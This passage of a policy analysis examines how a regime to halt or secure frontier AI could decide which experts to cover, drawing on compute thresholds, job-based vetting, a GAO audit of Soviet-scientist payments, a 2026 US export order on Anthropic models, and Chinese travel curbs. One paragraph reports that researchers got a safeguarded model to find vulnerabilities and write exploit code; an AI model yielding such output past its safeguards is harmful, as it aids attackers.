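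Even without the loophole, the test would miss researchers who invent better methods using only a few chips and never join a large training run. The test suits a regime aimed at secret large projects much better than one aimed at new ideas.

### Fixed and moving lines

A fixed threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP is easy to understand, but the group it covers changes every year. If companies remain free to build larger models, more models will pass the threshold, including many that are nowhere near the frontier. The rule will then cover more people, and a smaller share of them will have experience training frontier models.

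Recall can fall at the same time. If training efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would need only 10²² after a little over four years. Engineers who trained it with 10²² FLOP would have produced the same abilities, but the test would not cover them.

A moving line avoids some of this by following the frontier. The rule could cover work on any run at least one-tenth the size of the largest known run. Suppose the largest is 10²⁶ FLOP, so the line is 10²⁵, and an engineer is covered because she works on a run of 2 × 10²⁵. If the largest run grows fourfold in a year, the line rises to 4 × 10²⁵. If the rule compares her old run with the new line, she is released after a year, although she has forgotten very little. If it uses the line on the date of the run, she stays covered for the full five years.

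Comparing a researcher's past training run with the current line could suit a rule against leaks, since what she knows may no longer be much of a secret. For a rule against secret projects, the line on the date of the run makes more sense. Either way, she may be unable to find out whether she is covered, because companies often do not publish the size of their runs. Scher and colleagues could give confident estimates for only some of the notable models they plotted.

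Once a treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody can lawfully gain the experience that the fixed test describes, so five years later the test would cover only people who had broken the ban. If a moving line followed the largest recent run, and that run was a legal one just under 10²⁴, the line would fall to about 10²³ and begin to cover people doing work that the treaty allows and already monitors.

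The halt that Scher and colleagues want could last for decades. In its sixth year, the people who trained the last large models would probably still be a secret project's best recruits, so a fixed level with a five-year limit would release them too early. Counting the five years back from the start of the halt, instead of from the current date, would keep them on the list for as long as the halt lasted, so a drafter who chose this rule should attach only light duties to it.

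### What could prove it

Employers hold the best evidence of who has trained frontier models. Personnel files show who worked where and when, project records show who was on which team, and computer logs may show which account started a training job. But a start-up that has closed may have left no records, and a foreign company may refuse to share its own. Job titles help little, since some AI companies call nearly everyone a member of technical staff.

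Contributor lists are public, so a regulator can use them without the company's cooperation. However, being listed does not show that a person spent three months on pretraining. A regulator could reasonably use a list to decide whom to ask, and then rely on other evidence to establish whether they have that experience.

The remaining option is sworn declarations, in which people state what they worked on and when, with a penalty for lying. These could reach people whose employers have disappeared or will not cooperate. A data engineer may not know how many FLOP her employer used to train a model, so the form should ask which model she worked on and leave the regulator to find out how much compute it took. A more serious problem is that the regulator has to decide whether to believe her. The United States faced the same problem when it paid former Soviet weapons scientists.

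### The American audit of payments to weapons scientists

In 1994 the US Department of Energy set up the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, a programme that supplemented the pay of former Soviet weapons scientists who did civilian research and tried to create private-sector jobs for them. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007, GAO-08-189), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined whether the money reached the intended scientists.

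The department sorted participants into three categories. Category I covered people with direct experience of researching, developing, designing, producing or testing weapons of mass destruction. Category II covered people with indirect experience in underlying technologies that such weapons could use, and Category III covered people with no relevant experience. Under the department's guidance, at least 60 per cent of the people on each project had to have relevant experience from before 1991, which meant Category I or II.

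An American national laboratory proposed each project and assigned its participants to categories. To be paid, each scientist then declared their experience to one of three organisations that handled the money, using detailed codes for skills such as designing detonators or spreading biological agents. The director of the scientist's institute certified the declaration, and then the ministry that oversaw the institute did too.

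GAO had complete payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants, of whom 3,472, or 54 per cent, claimed no weapons experience. Those 3,472 received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. About 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. On 58 of the 97 projects, fewer than 60 per cent of the participants had the required experience. The auditors chose the projects by judgement, not at random, so these proportions may not hold for the whole programme, which reported supporting more than 16,770 people.

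The figures are based on what people claimed, and some may have kept quiet about secret work. When a 2005 audit found that 90 per cent of the participants on one project lacked weapons experience, officials at the responsible laboratory said the finding was "just plain wrong" because the scientists had been told not to discuss their past. But GAO found from the payment records that nothing had stopped the project leader and other scientists from declaring weapons experience.

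Department officials said each project went through eight to ten stages of review, but many of the reviewers relied on one another. Senior representatives of five national laboratories said they lacked the time or means to check credentials and thought this was mainly the department's job. The department usually checked only the leading scientists on a project. One of the payment organisations had never checked anyone's background, and another relied on the institute's certificate because the Russian government would not release scientists' CVs.

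Some of the errors were basic. A laboratory official was confident that one Russian institute employed former biological weapons scientists. When the auditors visited, the project leader told them that neither he nor the institute had ever worked on such weapons, and the department cancelled the project. For another project, to develop straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, the department reviewed 18 people. The programme later paid 24 people, only five of whom the department had reviewed.

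Officials also disagreed about whom the programme was for. One laboratory representative doubted that it should include people born in the mid-1960s or later. Another wanted to include people born in 1980 or later, and officials at a third laboratory argued that age and actual experience did not matter, because older scientists pass on what they know. That last argument also applies to AI. If colleagues can teach frontier methods in a few months, a test based on personal experience will always lag behind the spread of the skill.

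After the audit, the department's intelligence office began checking the participant lists for all projects, according to GAO's record of its recommendations. The department also decided to end more than 50 projects at lower-priority institutes by 2010. An AI regime would probably need a similar independent check from the start.

The incentives would also be the opposite. The ex-Soviet scientists gained from being in the programme, which sent money to their personal bank accounts. Their institutes gained too, and officials at ten of the 22 institutes the auditors visited said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. AI experts would face interviews and monitoring, so many would prefer to stay off the list. Their employers might certify as few people as possible, and a government with a secret project would certify none of its staff.

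The errors would then be much harder to find. GAO could count the ineligible people in the programme because each had been paid, but an expert who falsely denies having worked on a frontier model leaves no such record. A partial remedy is to have everyone who makes a declaration name their closest colleagues, who would probably name anyone who had stayed silent. This would work fairly well at an ordinary company but badly on a secret state project where everyone had agreed to lie.

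Another remedy is to pay covered experts. Scher and colleagues mention, alongside penalties, payments to Soviet scientists as a precedent for keeping experts out of banned research. A salary would give people a reason to come forward, but it would also attract those with little experience and employers who wanted a subsidy, as the American programme did.

### What experience proves when AI agents do the work

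Experience of training models used to show that a person could write the code and run the experiments. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, now do much of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code being added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without meaningful human involvement (Nolan, 2026).

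An engineer who supervises AI agents could truthfully swear that she wrote almost none of the training code, and the company's code records might confirm it. The sample test should therefore cover people who do the listed work "personally or by directing AI systems".

AI agents can also run the experiments. Fortune (2026) described a trial in which Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, left an agent working for two days on the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened the training time. Together, these changes made training 11 per cent faster on a larger but still fairly small model.

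In October, *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) reported a more demanding trial. The researchers gave four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-4B, and a one-sentence goal of raising its score on a set of tests as high as possible. Each agent had a server with eight chips. The agents chose the data, adjusted the training methods and exchanged results, and nobody gave them research advice. After 104 hours, the model's average score had risen from 15.9 to 67.3, against 66.5 for the version that Alibaba's own specialists had post-trained to follow instructions. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know about, it scored 48.2 against 47.9 for Alibaba's version. The campaign cost about $11,800, of which about $1,100 was for the agents and the rest for the chips.

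This is strong evidence that post-training experience now shows less about a person's expertise than it did. Someone who had never post-trained a model could have typed the goal, but people with a good deal of experience had built the system, which supplied working training code, cleaned data and automatic recovery from failures. In the campaign's own scoring, running that starter code without any research raised the model's score from 16.1 to 36.4, about 40 per cent of the improvement the agents eventually reached. Zhou and colleagues describe the system as open, so people without this expertise may be able to use it.

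The result also has limits. The agents combined known methods and used public data, much of which its publishers had produced with stronger models. Alibaba's own reasoning version of the same small model, which works through a problem before answering, scored 80.5 and 63.0, well above the agents' version. The campaign used about 3,100 chip-hours, or around 10²² FLOP if the chips were comparable to H100s, which is a hundredth of the level in the sample test. None of the experiments described here involved pretraining on thousands of chips, so experience of pretraining and cluster engineering at that scale is still a better guide to a person's expertise than experience of post-training.

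Agents have been weakest at deciding when to abandon an approach. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, examined 1,338 attempts by agents to post-train small models. The agents reliably fixed bugs and adjusted settings, but changed their basic strategy between consecutive training runs only 2.1 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, a second agent reviewed the work, and the main agent adopted all 22 of its suggestions about details but none of the 21 that called for a different strategy. When a person told the agent once, partway through, to switch strategy, the final score was up to 17.44 points higher than when the agent continued alone with the same remaining budget.

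Agents showed the same weakness more severely in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, then asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, but a different company's model failed in nearly all the same ways when given one of the tasks.

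Those two studies mostly used models that their makers have since replaced. The newer agents in the Athanor campaign still settled on the same public collection of training data within the first hour and tried few alternatives, but on average they matched Alibaba's specialists. Poor judgement about strategy is therefore a smaller obstacle when a good method is already public.

AI agents are still better at carrying out a plan than at choosing one, so a drafter who wanted a shorter list could limit the sample test to people who chose the training method or decided which experiments received computing power. This would exclude much of the routine engineering staff. It would be risky today because a secret project would still want engineers who know how large runs fail, but the risk should shrink as agents take over more of that work.

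A definition that includes people who direct AI systems would cover a rich amateur who gave a one-sentence goal to agents on a large cluster, even if he could not explain how the training worked. That is the right result if the regime is meant to stop banned training runs, but a drawback if it is meant to keep track of know-how, because he has none.

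## Covering people by employer and job

Company records show an engineer's employer and current job, so these are easier to establish than what she did on a training run four years ago. A rule can name certain companies and cover everyone who works there, or it can list particular jobs and put heavier duties on the people in them who could do the most harm.

### Everyone at a named company

A rule that covers "anyone employed by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google" is easy to write, and people can tell without a lawyer whether it applies to them. China already requires official approvals for staff of some named AI firms.

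A rule that covers everyone at a named company also covers its recruiters, accountants and salespeople, and it becomes less precise as the company gets bigger. Alphabet, Google's parent, employs well over 150,000 people, while Scher and colleagues estimate that all the top AI companies together have about 5,000 technical staff. A drafter could name only Google DeepMind, the subsidiary that trains the models, but Alphabet could then take a team out of the rule's coverage by moving it to another subsidiary, even if the team's work stayed the same.

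The rule also misses people at companies that nobody has listed yet. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, left in May 2024 and announced a new AI company the next month. A rule naming OpenAI would have stopped covering him on his last day, and would not have covered his new colleagues until somebody amended it. Defining companies by what they do, such as training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, would avoid the need for such amendments, but the rule would not cover a start-up until it had trained a model that large.

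A list of companies is good enough for assigning a light duty, such as attending a briefing on what the law forbids, but not for deciding who may change jobs or travel.

### Posts in the nuclear weapons programme

American nuclear agencies choose people by job. In 2004 the Department of Energy, which builds the country's nuclear weapons, issued a regulation for its Human Reliability Program. It required certification for anyone whose job involved handling, guarding or transporting nuclear explosives, or gave them access to bomb-sized quantities of weapons material or knowledge of weaknesses in the protection of shipments. Officials could add other jobs in which someone might do comparable damage. People in these jobs needed a high-level security clearance, a yearly medical and psychological assessment, a yearly review by a supervisor, and random drug and alcohol tests. The same requirements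 applied to contractors' employees, who do most of the work at the weapons laboratories.

The armed forces' Personnel Reliability Program has traditionally graded posts as well. A "critical" post combines access to nuclear weapons with technical knowledge of them, and a "controlled" post, such as an armed guard's, involves access without that knowledge.

Both programmes first identify the jobs to cover, then assess the people in them. A guard needs certification even if he knows no physics, while a gifted weapons theorist who never goes near a warhead may not need it. This suits the programmes' purpose of keeping unstable, careless or disloyal people away from the weapons. Someone who moves to an unlisted job is no longer covered.

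### Posts at an AI company

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, written after the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, applies the same principle to AI companies. Under its proposal, employees whose access could enable more harm would be vetted more thoroughly.

| Post | What the holder could do | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff | Little that an outsider could not | Immigration status and government watch lists |
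| Users of unreleased models | Obtain answers that the public version would refuse | Review of the person's ties to certain countries |
| People who test models for weapons or hacking ability | Obtain dangerous information as a routine part of the job | The same review, with some people kept out of some tests |
| The few who can move model weights or disable safeguards | Give away the whole model, or strip its protections | Detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |

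A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, of whom 50 can move the weights, and a full investigation takes 40 hours per person. Investigating everyone would take 80 investigators one year, while one investigator could investigate the 50 in the same time.

For the highest grade, Just Security suggests adapting the criteria in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which American officials use to decide who may hold a security clearance. The criteria include foreign influence, preference for another country and money troubles. They help officials judge whether someone is trustworthy, but a drafter still has to decide whom officials should vet. The SL5 Standard for AI Security also proposes graded vetting, monitoring and access controls. SL5 is the highest of five security levels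 that researchers at RAND, a policy institute, defined for AI companies, and it is meant to withstand the most capable governments.

The grades would have to be based on computer permissions, because job titles at AI companies are so uninformative. This helps the regulator, because a company's systems record which accounts can copy the weights and when each account gained and lost that permission.

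The second grade may not stay small. Claude already writes most of the new code at Anthropic, and if employees work with versions that customers cannot yet use, nearly every engineer uses an unreleased model. A better test would be whether an employee can use the model with its safeguards off.

Grading by access also ranks people badly if the regime is meant to stop secret projects. A system administrator who can copy the weights would be in the highest grade. The researcher who planned the pretraining run may never need that permission and could be two grades lower, although she would be more useful to a secret project. A regime with that aim needs a second list, of jobs in which people learn how to train a frontier model. The tasks in the sample test for frontier training experience would be a reasonable start.

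Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities already write down such gradings in technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. They use the plans to employ foreign staff without breaking the deemed-export rule. In these plans, the Bureau of Industry and Security looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. In most industries, a log of who opened which file is enough to trace a leak. But an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file, so Just Security recommends recording employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

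### The June 2026 licence order

Nationality, a much cruder criterion, was tried at Anthropic that summer. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

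After the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 June. The letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied even inside the company's offices.

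The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, effective immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not mention.

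The two sides disagreed about whether the order was justified. Anthropic tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei refused when the administration told him to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026).

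On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that dropped the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In effect, this replaced nationality with employer as the test for access, so of two foreign engineers with the same passport, only the one at an approved company could use Mythos. The letter left the restrictions on Fable in place, so Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos but not Fable, the version with more safeguards.

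This odd situation lasted four days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, including for deemed exports, on 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and access returned the next day.

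The order also had a doubtful legal basis. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had concluded in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the department's powers.

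The controls ended before a court decided the question, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires the release of technology, and that someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the code. Giving employees direct access to the weights, however, probably is a release. Existing law therefore best supports restrictions on foreign staff in the small group of jobs that a graded system would put in its top tier.

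### Nationality and contacts

Lutnick acted because he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and similar countries would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order also covered Canadians and Britons, but not American citizens, whom a foreign service might bribe. For the purpose Lutnick gave, the criterion covered many people who were unlikely to help those services and may have missed others who would.

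Nationality is also a less clear criterion than it seems. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) named three senior people at Anthropic who were born abroad, Chris Olah, Andrej Karpathy and Amanda Askell, and noted that Reuters could not determine their citizenship. Export law does not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so a researcher from Beijing stops being a foreign person when she receives her green card, even though her knowledge, relatives and loyalties have not changed.

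The available figures give only an upper limit on how many people such a rule would affect. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them must have become citizens or permanent residents since then, and an American with a doctorate from Oxford counts as educated abroad. The companies do not publish how many of their staff are foreign persons. If only a third of the 70 per cent are foreign persons, the rule would restrict nearly a quarter of the leading AI researchers in the United States.

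That would be a large loss to the companies, and perhaps a gain to China, which recruits the same people. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued to the government that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI, citing The Information. Officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models before the June order, but dropped the idea after the industry objected, according to Just Security.

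The alternative is to look at a person's ties. Under section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology, nationality alone does not bar someone from access. An employer can rely on a security clearance from its own government or screen its staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. The section applies to foreign companies that receive American defence goods and employ people of other nationalities, so an AI company in California could copy the test but could not use the exemption.

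A nationality rule restricts a Chinese citizen who has lived in California for twelve years and never goes back to China, but not an American who owns part of a firm in Shenzhen and flies there every month. A contacts test would pick out the American instead, improving both precision and recall.

But a contacts test and a nationality rule overlap more than this example suggests. An immigrant who regularly phones her parents in Shanghai has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and most immigrants have similar ties. Unless screeners distinguish family from officials and business partners, a contacts test will restrict much the same people as a nationality rule, after asking them more intrusive questions. A contacts test also depends partly on what people disclose, which was the weakness of the American payments to Soviet scientists.

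Some cases would still need a licence. Each application covers one person, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. Nationals of partner countries can sometimes use exceptions, but Just Security finds no comparable exception for Chinese nationals, and the policy under the military rules is to refuse them licences. Just Security expects companies to keep Chinese employees out of work meant to get weapons information out of a model, such as some chemical and biological tests, but otherwise let them use models. This would also restrict people by nationality, but only in a few jobs.

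All these criteria matter mainly to a government trying to keep its technology from rivals. Under a treaty to halt AI development, an American who trains a banned model in Texas does as much damage as a foreigner would, so each government would have to watch its own citizens.

### Who does the vetting

Companies have difficulty investigating their own staff for foreign ties. Most of the leading American AI companies are headquartered in California, where an employer who commissions an outside background report on someone must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate.

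In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the Anthropic order, President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) had listed wider access to government vetting among the options for voluntary cooperation, but rated that whole approach low on security because companies could choose whether to take part.

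Under the arrangement Just Security favours, the government would keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. That would ease the conflict with California law, but an employee who lost her access would have no reasons to dispute, which makes a right of appeal more important.

### A small team for cryptography

The most selective version of coverage by job appeared in December 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small, dedicated team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the *New York Times* account of the request.

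Two days after that report, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They were also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause or a small team. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

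If a rule covers a team with a fixed membership, everyone on the team knows it applies to them, and a few people can take on heavy duties without disrupting the whole company. But if the company left the researchers who discovered the weaknesses off the team, they would still know what they had found. Someone outside the team who could use the same model without safeguards might also find the weaknesses again, so restricting the models probably protects more than restricting a list of people.

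The NSA may go further and require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to draft rules described in a Reuters report, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* (The Jerusalem Post). Reuters could not establish how widely the rules would apply or who would enforce them. It also reported that Google had paused its research, but VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, found it unclear whether every company had complied.

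American clearances normally go only to citizens, so this requirement would make nationality a criterion again. Experts quoted in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) expect it to bar the companies' foreign staff even from research they wrote themselves. They also doubt that it would work, since foreign companies do the same research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to decide who sees such work. His argument is stronger for cryptography than for AI research in general, because a few people can keep a specific weakness in a cipher secret, at least for a time.

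### People the payroll misses

Anthropic credited the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations with helping to test Fable's safeguards before its release. Their staff may learn how to get past a model's protections, but they would not be Anthropic employees. A rule covering all employees of named companies would miss these testers and contractors. A list of jobs can cover both groups if it describes the work and applies to whoever does it, as the Energy Department's programme did with contractors.

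Cloud companies raise a similar problem. Customers could use Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and after the June order, Anthropic had to ask Amazon's cloud business to cut off access. An administrator with enough control over the servers that run a model might be able to copy its weights. The highest grade should include those few administrators, whoever employs them, but not the thousands of other data-centre workers. Chip designers have no such access, and regulators concerned about better chips would do better to watch chip companies, as Scher and colleagues suggest.

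Academics mostly fall outside both versions. No legislature would cover everyone at a university, and a professor's job does not give her access to a frontier model's weights. A graded rule would cover her only while she tested models for a company. If the regime is meant to stop new training methods, she may be the person it should cover, but regulators could not identify her by her job.

A graded rule based on permissions and posts would miss people who have just left a company to found their own. Nuclear programmes can tolerate such departures because the people who leave can't take the weapon with them. An AI regime could require people who leave the highest-graded posts, or posts where they learned frontier training, to report each new employer for a fixed period. The former employer's records would show when the period began, and the duty would apply to founders even before they announced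 their new companies.

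## Covering people named by officials

Officials can also list the individuals they consider important, without a general rule that describes them. A listed engineer stays covered when she changes jobs or founds a company. The United States and the former Soviet states did something similar when they tracked several hundred nuclear scientists. The main current example in AI is China, where officials reportedly choose which people at private companies must ask permission before traveling abroad.

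China also published new exit rules in July 2026. Press coverage often treats these rules and the travel approvals as one measure, but they cover different people, and journalists know of the approvals only from anonymous sources.

### The travel approvals

Beijing has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, but rarely by staff of private firms. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States but had not forbidden travel there. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their travel plans, though they did not always need approval.

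On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported a stricter policy, in a story that ThePrint republished in full as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). According to its unnamed sources, government agencies had begun to require approval before any foreign trip by people in advanced AI work whom the agencies considered strategically important. These people included start-up founders, researchers and executives, and officials had told them about the requirement. Bloomberg named Alibaba and DeepSeek as two of the employers.

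Bloomberg's sources said that officials judge how important each person is to the country "rather than just their seniority or place of employment". TrendForce repeats this in *China Reportedly Tightens Overseas Travel Rules for AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) but omits "just", so it loses the possibility that rank and employer still count. Bloomberg could not establish which roles or what level of seniority might put someone on the list, and Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, also found the criteria unclear. An engineer at DeepSeek therefore has no published test for whether she is likely to be added to the list.

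The size of the list is also unknown. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* mentions several thousand researchers but gives no source. The papers on DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 credit 544 names between them, so a list of 3,000 would be more than five times as long. Even allowing for the other Chinese companies that train large models, it would probably include many people who are not central to the work. The figure may instead be the number of people officials could choose from.

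The Next Web also reports that leading researchers at private companies have had to hand their passports to their employers, sometimes under company policy and sometimes under government guidance. It attributes this to Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's story mentions the practice only at state-owned enterprises. If the account is right, a researcher who hands over her passport may not know whether she is on a ministry's list or her company is being cautious.

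Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the policy had been extended to families. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, says that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips, and that officials plan to lengthen the list over time. A Taiwanese summary by 黃 (2026), *怕都跑去美國？*, notes that the restriction is not a blanket ban and that nobody yet knows whether it applies to the relatives of everyone on the list.

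Nearly all of this depends on one news organisation's anonymous sources, and the outlets that repeated the story did not independently confirm it. China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May. The reports are still plausible because China had already imposed similar controls on its rare-earth experts.

### The published exit rules

The exit rules are a regulation of the State Council, China's cabinet, known as Order 841. Premier Li Qiang signed it, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), and it took effect on 15 September. Much of it concerns travel warnings, false visa applications and the agencies that handle travellers' paperwork. Article 4, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives in Chinese and English, lets officials bar Chinese citizens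 from leaving the country on three grounds:

- police have detained them for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally;
- they have broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests;
- they have violated rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security.

The third ground in Article 4 matters most for AI. It covers an engineer only if she has violated a rule, however important she is, whereas the travel approvals reportedly cover people who have done nothing wrong.

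| | Reported travel approvals | Published exit rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Text of Order 841 |
| Who is covered | People in advanced AI work whom officials judge strategically important | Citizens on one of the three grounds |
| Effect | Must get approval before a foreign trip | May not leave China |
| Length | Unknown | Six months to three years on the first two grounds, no set limit on the third |
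| Notice | Officials told the people concerned | Written notice, with exceptions for national security and criminal investigations |
| Relatives | Some spouses and children | Only if a ground applies to them too |

Commentators disagree about how to read the third ground. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, write that the order creates no general system of exit approvals and that officials may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note by a Japanese export-control body, describes the article as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, whether or not the person has violated export rules.

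The wording supports Song and Guan, because the article requires a violation. But the exit and entry law that took effect in 2013 already allows bans on national-security grounds, and Cheng Xiezhong, a Chinese legal scholar quoted by Asia Times (2026), said the order only spells out one case of this. Officials could use the older law to stop a researcher with a clean record, so CISTEC may be closer to the truth in practice.

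It may also be easy to violate the rules without noticing. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether a conversation, remote access to a system or a portable device could count as sending controlled technology abroad. They suggest that key technical staff check before travelling whether what they know is controlled, and keep a record of the check. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry or another department can decide on a ban without a court finding that a violation took place. For the second ground, a provincial government can make the decision once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts, as Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) points out.

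In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that the grounds "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" and that outsiders will learn how China applies them only from actual cases. Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, was harsher in Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), saying the rules "legalize" border controls that previously had no basis in law and give enforcement agencies more discretion.

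The best-documented case in AI came before Order 841. Manus, an AI start-up that began in China and moved to Singapore, agreed to a takeover by Meta worth about $2 billion. In March 2026 Chinese regulators summoned its chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and later barred them from leaving, according to a Reuters report cited by TrendForce. Officials were investigating the takeover, so the two men were not necessarily on a list of important people. The authorities could therefore stop named individuals from travelling without Order 841.

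### How officials find the names

China has not published how it picks AI experts, but its treatment of the rare-earth industry gives some idea of how it might. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, and China dominates the techniques for separating them. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the commerce ministry had asked companies for lists of their technical specialists. Asia Business Daily's *China Tightens Rare Earth Controls... Collecting Even Technicians' Personal Information* says the lists had to include each person's expertise, education and research experience. TrendForce's *China's New Rare Earth Rules Reportedly Target Experts, Curb Overseas Travel* says companies also had to collect the specialists' passports.

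Under this method, officials make the final decision but employers supply the names. The list can therefore have the same gaps as a rule based on employer and job, and people are less likely to notice them. For example, no employer will submit the name of a specialist who works alone or for a company the ministry has never heard of.

Asia Times describes measures that authorities then tried out in parts of the country. The measures barred some rare-earth staff from working for similar companies abroad for three years after leaving their jobs, and required relatives of core personnel to apply well before travelling. Staff in key posts had to tell the Communist Party in advance if their children planned to study abroad. However, observers found that people who had retired or resigned did not have to explain their travel plans unless they worked for a foreign company. A list can in principle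 keep covering a person who changes jobs, but only if someone keeps reporting where that person is, and the employer stops reporting when the person leaves.

Even honest employers can produce a poor list. Suppose a ministry asks ten AI companies for their 30 most important people each. Five of the companies have 50 people each who could lead a dangerous project, and the other five have ten each, so the target group is 300. The first five each name 30 of the right people and leave out 20. The other five each name all ten of theirs and add 20 others to reach 30. The ministry gets 300 names, of which 200 are right, so both recall and precision are 67 per cent.

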